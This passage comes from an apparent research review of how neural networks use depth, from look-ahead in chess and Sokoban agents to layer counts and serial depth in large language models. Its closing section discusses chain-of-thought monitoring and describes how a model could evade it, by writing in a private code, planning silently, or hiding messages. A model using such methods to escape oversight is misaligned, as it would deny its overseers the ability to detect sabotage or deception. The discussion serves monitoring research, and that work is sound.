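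The largest networks had 8 layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones varied both depth and width but reported the exchange rate only for total compute, so it isn't clear which of them improved the networks' judgement. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found that playing strength grew similarly with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

### Telling search from memorized judgement

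Researchers have three main ways to tell whether a strong move came from looking ahead or from recognizing a pattern, and each has a weakness.

Researchers can alter a network's internal representation of a future move and check whether its present move changes. But the alteration can also disrupt a pattern detector that uses the same square, which could change the present move too.

Researchers can also test networks on unusual positions, where memorized judgement should get worse. However, a search that relies on learned evaluations would get worse there too, so the drop in performance in Fischer random chess does not rule out internal look-ahead.

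Finally, researchers can give the network extra steps on the same input. These should improve its plans if it is searching, but not if it is looking up an answer. This test works only for networks that can run their layers again, which an ordinary chess transformer cannot do.

Ruoss and colleagues tested unusual positions but did not intervene inside their models. Jones varied only the search outside the network. So neither study shows what happens within a forward pass.

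### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened on Leela's policy network, which outputs a move in one forward pass. It has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and a token position for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies with the second and the player follows up with the third.

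They made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its internal vector for one square with the vector from the altered position. Doing this at layer 10 for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Among squares unrelated to the change or to the first and third moves, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

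One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight for that connection to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 percent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

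Other heads follow the movement rules of particular pieces. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the layers. Leela therefore has many copies of the same rules, as expected of a network without loops. When the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from reading the third move's square, Leela gave the correct move a much lower probability in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

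Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not show that Leela compares several lines, as search requires. They also chose difficult puzzles, many with sacrifices, and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move, counting four moves by the player and three replies. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still higher than for an untrained network. L12H12 also carried information back from fifth and seventh moves when the squares formed the same pattern, so Leela seems to apply one mechanism at several distances instead of a separate rule for each.

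Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good moves. Disrupting the third-move square in the line that began with one move often made Leela more likely to choose the other. L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line separately. This suggests that the network evaluates at least two lines in parallel within one forward pass. Cruz says the results don't show whether Leela is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing it on chess with slightly altered rules.

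### When judgement overrides look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela sometimes computes the right move and then plays a different one. They read a move from each stage of the network by switching off the contributions of all later layers, then had these partial networks play a tournament.

| Layers used | 0 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
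|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Most of the gain came in the last three layers, starting with the one that contains L12H12. A network trained with only 12 layers would not necessarily play at 1117. Training rewarded only the final output, so the earlier layers may hold useful information that the output stage cannot yet decode.

In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier interventions and probes on them. Look-ahead worked much as it does in solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. But 87.3 percent of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead.

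The researchers suspected that Leela's late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they adjusted its internal vectors to put less weight on the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same adjustment but failed 129 that it had solved before. So look-ahead and learned judgement operate in the same forward pass, and judgement can override the correct answer even when look-ahead has found it.

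A short external search would catch most of these errors. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search used to create Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. The training objective would therefore have favoured the correct move, but positions like these probably never came up in training.

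*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that raising a network's skill setting, without changing its weights, moves important computation into deeper layers. The paper compares this with human players, who plan further ahead as they improve. The finding is consistent with the network looking further ahead at higher skill settings, but the location of the computation does not show what the layers compute.

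### Parallel plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning matters. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC, a recurrent network for such tasks. It learns by trial and error and has no built-in search or model of the game. The standard version runs three layers three times before every move, and its memory carries over to the next move. Each grid square has its own part of the memory, so the network can work on the whole board in parallel.

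Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a network of this type on 8×8 boards with four boxes. They trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever would. Together, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grow at once. Extending a route from both ends at once takes half as many rounds as extending it from one end, so the network uses parallel work to save serial steps.

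The network also revises its plans. In some levels it first extends a short route, then abandons it for a longer one when the short route proves impossible. Bush and colleagues also saw planning in levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes, walls that appeared and disappeared, or no agent on the board.

Researchers tested whether the plans control behaviour using 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They edited the network's memory so that it represented the long path as the plan. Edits in the third layer made the agent take the long path in 98.8 percent of attempts and push the box along the long path in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively.

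Extra steps improved the plans as well. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 more rounds through its three layers. Over these rounds, the probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more and more accurately. During training, pausing began to help the agent solve more levels as the plan representations emerged. This network passed all three tests, so it is the clearest case here of learned search. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence, so recurrence is not essential.

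*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that some channels of the network's memory record planned paths, and that small learned filters extend these paths from square to square. Other connections prune paths that fail, which works as a form of backtracking.

A network's judgement can replace part of this search as training proceeds. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compared how often a similar network solved levels with and without eight extra thinking steps. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve those without the extra time.

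### Depth against width in goal-reaching tasks

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares depth and width on simulated robots that must reach a goal. A critic network learns which future states tend to follow from a state and an action, and an actor network learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to the goal. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near the goal.

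| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in the hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid robot reaches a goal | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid robot in a U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Widening the 4-layer networks from 256 neurons per layer to as many as 2,048 helped, but 8-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer did better than the widest networks in all three tasks compared. The widest network has about 32 times as many weights between its hidden layers as the 8-layer network, so parameter count cannot explain the result. The gap was largest for the humanoid, whose input has 268 numbers.

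Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid collapsed near the wall with 64 layers and learned to vault over the wall with 256. Performance in the maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though training took 134 hours instead of 3. Wang and colleagues mostly doubled the depth from one test to the next, so the thresholds are approximate.

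These jumps are not evidence of internal search, because nobody has intervened on these networks' plans or given a trained network extra steps. The critic's ratings suggest that the deeper network evaluates positions more accurately. In one maze, the 4-layer critic gave high ratings to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even if they were behind a wall, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the route around the wall. The critic receives no map, so the 64-layer version must have stored the maze's layout in its weights.

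Depth also changes what data a network collects. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data. When a deep network had collected the data, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When a shallow network had collected it, both did poorly. The benefit of depth therefore comes partly from greater capacity to learn and partly from better exploration.

One experiment trained networks on goals at most 3 units from the start, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away around a wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest. Deeper networks can thus combine short routes they have learned into new, longer ones, though a critic that estimates distance well could do this without searching.

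The advantage of depth depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues found little or no gain beyond four layers with several other common algorithms. With a fixed set of recorded data, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes their algorithm as the main goal-reaching method that consistently improves with depth.

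Later work also suggests that ordinary deep networks don't make full use of their layers. *ANCRe* (2026) trained 16-layer and 64-layer networks on four similar tasks and found that the added depth helped more when training could rearrange the connections between layers. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trained the critic on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. In the hardest maze for the four-legged robot, a 2-layer network trained this way did about as well as an ordinary 16-layer one. On the humanoid task, the new method helped at every depth tested.

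## Layer counts, sparse experts and the use of depth in large language models

Researchers can test chess or Sokoban networks with any number of layers, but they have to study large language models in the shapes that developers choose, mostly based on cost. Width matters most for these models if they are growing wider and sparser while their layer counts stay about the same, but the published figures support only part of that description.

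### Published model shapes

The table lists ten large models, nine of which have open weights. OpenAI never released the weights of the tenth, GPT-3, but did publish its shape. A dense model has no separate experts and uses all its parameters on every token.

| Model | Year | Layers | Vector size | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 | 175 |
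| BLOOM | 2022 | 70 | 14,336 | 176 | 176 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 80 | 8,192 | 70 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 32 | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 94 | 4,096 | 235 | 22 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 92 | 5,120 | 355 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 1,040 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 36 | 2,880 | 117 | 5 |

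Models have become sparser. Kimi K2 uses about 3 percent of its parameters on a given token. Layer counts vary a lot but show no upward trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, has 61 layers, the same number as DeepSeek-V3.

All the sparse models in the table, however, have shorter vectors than GPT-3. Their extra width comes from experts, which add neurons but no room in the residual stream for intermediate results. By the earlier estimate for randomly chosen directions, a vector of GPT-3's size could hold about 142 arbitrary candidates from a set of 50,000, compared with about 83 for Kimi K2's and about 33 for gpt-oss-120b's.

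Developers also disagree about how wide and deep a model should be. The GLM-4.5 team reported making its model narrower and deeper than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 because deeper models reasoned better in its tests.

Redwood Research estimated how depth grows with model size across open models, using opaque serial depth instead of layer count. Depth rose roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model needs about 15 times the active parameters to be twice as deep. The exponent would be one third if developers kept the ratio of vector size to layers fixed, so width has grown slightly faster than depth. If active parameters grow as the square root of training compute, and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, as Redwood Research assumed, depth would grow by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years.

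The leading closed models are missing from the table because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose their layer counts. Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning whose opaque serial depth exceeded 17,000, and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That includes GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops its layers. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not give its depth, so outsiders cannot calculate the newer models' depth from his statement.

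### Serial depth as a property of circuits

A layer count is a crude measure of depth, because a layer in one design may contain more consecutive steps than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define depth using circuits, in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or applies a function to one number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. A network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has a size at most polynomial in the number of parameters, a limit that rules out lookup tables.

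Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, this is the depth of one forward pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so the published numbers are upper bounds, which researchers get by counting the gates in one particular circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and the ReLU. The second takes four because it also has to add four numbers in pairs, which needs two rounds. The output takes three, for a total depth of nine. With 1,024 neurons per layer, 256 times as many, each sum needs ten rounds and the depth rises to 25, which is less than triple.

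In transformers, as in Redwood Research's formula, depth grows in proportion to the number of layers but only logarithmically with the vector size and the text length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length. Dividing these bounds by the number of layers shows that width contributes little to them.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Vector size | Upper bound on depth | Bound per layer |
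|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 173 |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 183 |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 182 |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model's vectors are 4.7 times as long as the smallest model's, but its bound per layer is only 9 percent higher. Doubling the text length adds just 20 steps to the largest model's total, partly because most Gemma layers attend only to a short stretch of recent text.

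Some changes of architecture affect depth far more. A recurrent network, which passes an unreadable state from each token to the next, gains depth with every token it reads. Continuous thoughts multiply the depth of a forward pass by the number of thoughts. If a model can store unreadable vectors and retrieve them in later conversations, no formula based on its size and the length of its text bounds its depth.

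### Are sparse models less serial?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that sparse models probably have less serial depth than dense ones. They wrote a program that computes the bound automatically and ran it on a sparse design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active. The result was 4,096, against 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. (The program misses some shortcuts and overestimates the hand-calculated bounds by about 28 percent.)

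But the two models differ in more than sparsity. The sparse one has 28 layers instead of 48 and vectors of 2,048 numbers instead of 3,840, and the program evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of 131,072. Redwood Research's approximate formula, which has no term for experts, gives a depth of 1,960 for the sparse model and 3,936 for the other, so these differences alone would roughly halve the depth. Gemma's additional normalization steps in every layer may explain some of the remaining difference.

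Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so a developer can put active parameters into several experts per layer and use fewer layers. But sparse models don't have to be shallow. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers with 22 billion active parameters, while the dense Llama 2 70B has 80 layers.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, later ran the same program on Gemma 4 models with texts of 256,000 tokens. This time the sparse model had the higher count, with 21,235 for the sparse 26B A4B model and 13,750 for the dense 31B model. This difference is also misleading, because the program counts the steps of a sort in the sparse model's code. The code sorts the tokens by expert, so that each expert can process its tokens in a batch, and then restores the original order. The number of sorting steps grows with the square of the logarithm of the text length.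 Engels and colleagues note that the sort serves only efficiency and adds no real serial depth, and they give the same growth formula for both kinds of model. Neither comparison therefore shows that experts themselves make a model more or less serial.

### What counts as a readable intermediate result

The choice of readable points can change the measure far more than the number of layers does. DiffusionGemma, the main subject of Engels and colleagues' paper, writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, starting each block with random tokens and revising all of it in up to 48 passes. Each pass gives the next a draft of the text and a vector for every position. If people cannot read those vectors, the bound is 608,016, almost 29 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. It falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure, if the vectors are readable.

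To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues limited the information in the vectors. They kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent, and spread the remaining probability evenly. Performance on mathematics, science and programming tests stayed about the same. With the probability threshold, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text at or near that position. The lower figure therefore seems more realistic for this model, though Engels and colleagues warn that a differently trained model could use the same channel for something harder to read.

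In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed a rule for deciding what is readable before anyone trains the model. An intermediate result counts as readable under three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible values are still the tokens the model learned that way, with no new ones added.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data.

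Continuous thoughts, mixtures of tokens, and invented tokens without a human meaning all fail this test. Ordinary written reasoning passes even if later training turns it into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants a measure that companies can compute from a model's design. It recommends testing separately how informative the written reasoning is.

It also allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which permits tighter bounds. Gemma 3 1B has 22 layers that attend to the last 512 tokens, which take 73 steps each, and 4 that attend to the whole text, which take 79 each. Choosing the output token takes another 32. The total is 1,954 steps, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490 for the same model. Depth figures are comparable only if they are calculated with the same kind of gate and similar care in finding shortcuts.

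A count of serial steps can mislead even when it is applied consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high count because every layer runs two normalization procedures of about 100 steps each, which adds 12,200 steps over 61 layers. These procedures work on just 16 numbers at a time and have no learned parameters, so they could hardly carry out a search. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its own definition. It takes the extra depth of Kimi-K3 more seriously, because it comes from a form of attention that passes a state along the text.

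### What extra experts add

Adding experts increases a model's parallel capacity without adding layers, so sparse models offer a fairly direct test of whether that capacity improves reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that adding experts mostly improves memorization.

The first result is a theorem about one-layer transformers. The model receives a graph and must decide whether a path of two edges connects two given nodes. If the model's vectors are too short for the size of the graph, no number of experts is enough. Attention has to compress the information about the edges into one vector before the experts process it, and they can't recover what that vector leaves out. A dense model can solve the problem if its vectors have as many entries as the graph has nodes.

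This makes experts a poor use of parameters on the task. The parameter count grows with the number of experts times the square of the vector size, so a model with 100 experts must have vectors one tenth as long as those in a dense model of the same total size. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the theorem's limit is about 1,000 numbers per vector if we ignore constants. If the dense model's vectors are that long, the model with experts has only 100 numbers per vector. The theorem covers only a single layer, though, and Ma and Sojoudi's result on graph search showed how much a second layer can reduce the width a model needs.

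For pure memorization, by contrast, Jelassi and colleagues proved that a sparse model can need far fewer active parameters than a dense one. Suppose a model must store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for *n* random inputs made of vectors of size *m*. A dense model needs on the order of *n* parameters, all of them active. A sparse model can send each input to the expert that stores its label, so it needs only about √(*nm*) active parameters. With a million inputs and vectors of 100 numbers, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

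Trained models followed the same pattern. Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to memorize an artificial phone book and measured the largest book that each could recall with 90 percent accuracy. That size depended on total parameters, regardless of how many were active. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense one with ten times as many. The researchers also trained models to write out the shortest path between two nodes in 50-node graphs. Adding experts helped little on this task, while widening dense models kept improving performance.

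Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer language models on about 63 billion tokens. On factual questions, sparse models matched dense ones with the same total number of parameters. They did worse on mathematics and common-sense questions, and in mathematics the larger sparse models also showed a bigger gap in performance between problems from the training data and new ones. This comparison favours dense models in one respect, because at equal total size they do far more computation per token. When the researchers compared models with equal perplexity, sparse and dense models reasoned about equally well, and the sparse ones knew more facts.

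The models in each experiment all had the same number of layers, so the improvement in the dense models came from width. This shows that width can improve reasoning at constant depth if every token uses it.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied sparsity more systematically. Their models had 16 layers, 8 to 256 experts per layer, and 2 to 16 active experts per token. They trained all the main models on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts always lowered the training loss and improved answers to trivia questions. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as they added experts, and results on programming tests followed the same pattern.

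Active computation and the number of training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters and not just the active ones, explained most of the results in mathematics. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Accuracy peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of data.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that too many experts leave each one with too little training data. If a token uses 2 of 16 experts, each expert trains on an average of 16 billion of the 125 billion tokens. With 2 of 256, each trains on about 1 billion. That may be enough for an expert to store facts but not to learn a general procedure.

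The pattern held in models with 32 layers, after reinforcement learning, and with majority voting over 128 answers. Activating more experts only after training brought no lasting benefit. At small compute budgets, however, sparser models did better even in mathematics. Sparsity lowered performance only among models with many active parameters.

Nakamura and colleagues note that more training data could shift the optimum towards sparser models, which probably matters for current models. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter, and Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, or 15 per parameter. Both ratios are close to the one at which the small models peaked, so the large numbers of experts in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 may not have harmed their reasoning.

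The two papers also classify HellaSwag differently. In this test, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Jelassi and colleagues count it among the common-sense tests on which sparse models lag. Nakamura and colleagues group it with the memory tests and find that adding experts keeps improving performance on it. The distinction between memory and reasoning therefore depends partly on how researchers classify the tests, although both papers agree about mathematics.

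### How much of their depth models use

A model with 80 layers need not use them for a chain of 80 dependent steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such chains in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly using ten questions from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. If a layer normally adds the vector *c* to the residual stream and adds *c*′ after the skip, the relative change is

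‖*c* − *c*′‖ / ‖*c*‖,

where the bars denote the length of a vector.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did, whereas skipping one in the second half changed the output about as much but barely affected the layers after it. The layers in the second half therefore seem to do useful work largely independently of one another, more like a wide layer than a sequence of steps.

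Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Most layers in the second half had hardly any influence. Some decline is inevitable, because layer 70 at one token can affect later tokens only through the ten layers above it. This alone would produce a gradual decline, but the drop they found near the middle was sharp. When they converted the residual stream at each layer directly into a prediction, the predictions began to approach the final one at about the same point. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next token.

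Next they tested whether harder problems use more layers. They computed the average position of the layers that influence later tokens, weighted by influence. They did this for 20 mathematics problems at each of several difficulty levels and for 20 questions at each number of reasoning steps. The average did not move towards later layers as problems got harder. In an arithmetic example, the numbers needed for later operations mattered up to the same layer as those needed for the first, which would be odd if the model worked through the operations in order.

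This is good evidence against a search that advances one step per layer, but weaker evidence against the shortcuts that small transformers learn. A model that merges partial results in pairs needs only one more round for four steps than for two, and a shift of one or two layers would be easy to miss in an average over 80 layers.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those in each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads the same kind of work over more layers. However, a linear map can only show what the two models have in common. The larger model could also do additional work at every stage, which would appear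 as prediction error.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. For one measure, the researchers located the layer at which new contributions stop pointing against the existing contents of the residual stream and start reinforcing them. They call this layer's position the effective depth. The table compares ordinary instruction-following models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, on an easy language test (HellaSwag) and problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

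| Model size | Layers | Ordinary model, easy test | Ordinary model, AIME | Reasoning model, easy test | Reasoning model, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| 7B | 28 | 17 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 46 |

The transition comes roughly 55 to 75 percent of the way through the network in every case. Training models on long reasoning did not shift the transition consistently, so Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to their longer texts rather than to deeper computation per token. Harder problems shifted it by at most a few layers. The 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers and nearly the same effective depth, although the 7B model's vectors are more than twice as long.

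Even with a stable share, deeper models have more layers before the transition, with 43 in the largest and 16 in the smallest on the easy test. The share also depends heavily on the measure. Hu and colleagues tried two other measures, based on when the intermediate prediction comes to resemble the final one. For the base version of the 32B model on GSM8K, the three measures put the effective depth at 46, 57 and 59 of 64 layers. One of them put the effective depth of a small reasoning model at 1, while similar models scored above 20. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. The data are much stronger evidence that models use a similar proportion of their depth than that half of it is wasted.

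Training may be part of the reason, because language models learn to predict every token of a text, including questions whose wording nobody could predict. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, some to predict both questions and answers and others to predict only the answers. The answer-only models used more of their layers, and in all the models the later steps of a calculation extended into later layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a sparse model that repeats the same layers. On problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63 percent when trained only on the answers and 36 percent when trained on the questions too. The ordinary transformer scored 48 and 41 percent. The researchers examined only four problems closely, so the finding is preliminary, but it suggests that transformers can learn to use more of their depth than large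 language models do now.

### Removing layers and running them in parallel

Researchers can also test whether layers depend on one another by removing or reordering them in a trained model. Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) that language models tolerate the removal of a layer, or a swap of two neighbouring layers, nearly everywhere except at the beginning and end. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

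Running layers in parallel comes closest to exchanging depth for width. If *f* and *g* are what two successive layers compute from the residual stream *H*, the ordinary result is

*H* + *f*(*H*) + *g*(*H* + *f*(*H*)).

In parallel, both layers read the original stream, and the model adds up what they produce:

*H* + *f*(*H*) + *g*(*H*).

This is a single layer of twice the width with the same parameters. The two results are close if *g* hardly depends on what *f* has just added, and they differ if *g* builds on it. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Qi Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers of language models in parallel, averaged their outputs, and found that performance on many tasks declined only gradually.

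Mathematics was the clear exception. Csordás and colleagues report that all three of these studies found mathematical tasks such as GSM8K much more sensitive to removed or rearranged layers. In those tasks, some middle layers apparently depend on the results of earlier layers rather than only making small independent adjustments. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics for their own tests for that reason, but found no sign that models use more layers on harder problems. Both findings could be true if the model runs a fixed sequence of dependent steps on every mathematics problem, whatever its difficulty.

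The rearranged models had also been trained with their layers in the original order. Their failures in mathematics show that these particular weights need serial steps, but a model trained from the start with fewer, wider layers might have learned a more parallel method.

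## Frontier models answering without written reasoning

### The argument that long reasoning has to be written down

The number of layers in a language model limits how many dependent steps it can take before it has to write a token, however well it uses them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit. Later layers can influence earlier ones only through written tokens, so a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Developers or another AI system can then check that text for signs of sabotage or deception. The paper's roughly forty authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

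Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to do so. Written reasoning is a weaker safeguard on the second kind, because a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning could stop writing it. Even on the first kind, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. A model might write in a private code, or write down the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest silently. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they warn that new designs with more serial depth could remove the need to write.

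Under this argument, a model's layer count limits how many steps it can reason through silently, but not how much work it can do in parallel at each step. A person choosing among ten ways to hide a mistake considers them one after another, while a model that can consider all ten at once needs only one step. A wide enough model could therefore do more silent planning than its layer count suggests, but how much it actually does has to be measured.

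### Time horizons without written reasoning

Researchers report the result as a no-CoT time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. They collect problems, find or estimate how long each takes a person, make the model answer immediately, and fit a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

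success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *a* sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the rate is one half.

The curve can be very shallow. One fit to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives an *a* of about 0.55. With that slope, a model with a three-minute horizon would solve 22 percent of half-hour problems, but it would also fail on 22 percent of problems that take 18 seconds. It would solve 80 percent of problems about a twelfth as long as its horizon.

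Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that horizons had been doubling every nine months. The horizon is measured by how long problems would take a typical AIME participant, a strong high-school student. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate these times, using written reasoning, instead of timing students, and he says that real human data would be better.

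In 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues extended this work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Their human completion times assume that people have a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times come from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

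GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Horizons doubled every 373 days, with a 95 percent interval from 167 to 691 days. This trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers dropped any one model or used only questions with measured human times. The horizon of a single model is much less certain than the trend, and the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Models allowed to reason in writing have improved about twice as fast on software tasks, doubling their horizons every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most of the progress came from longer written reasoning.

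Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough to make complex, long-term plans for gaining power. They treat their figures as lower bounds, partly because reasoning models may do unusually badly when forced to answer immediately.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

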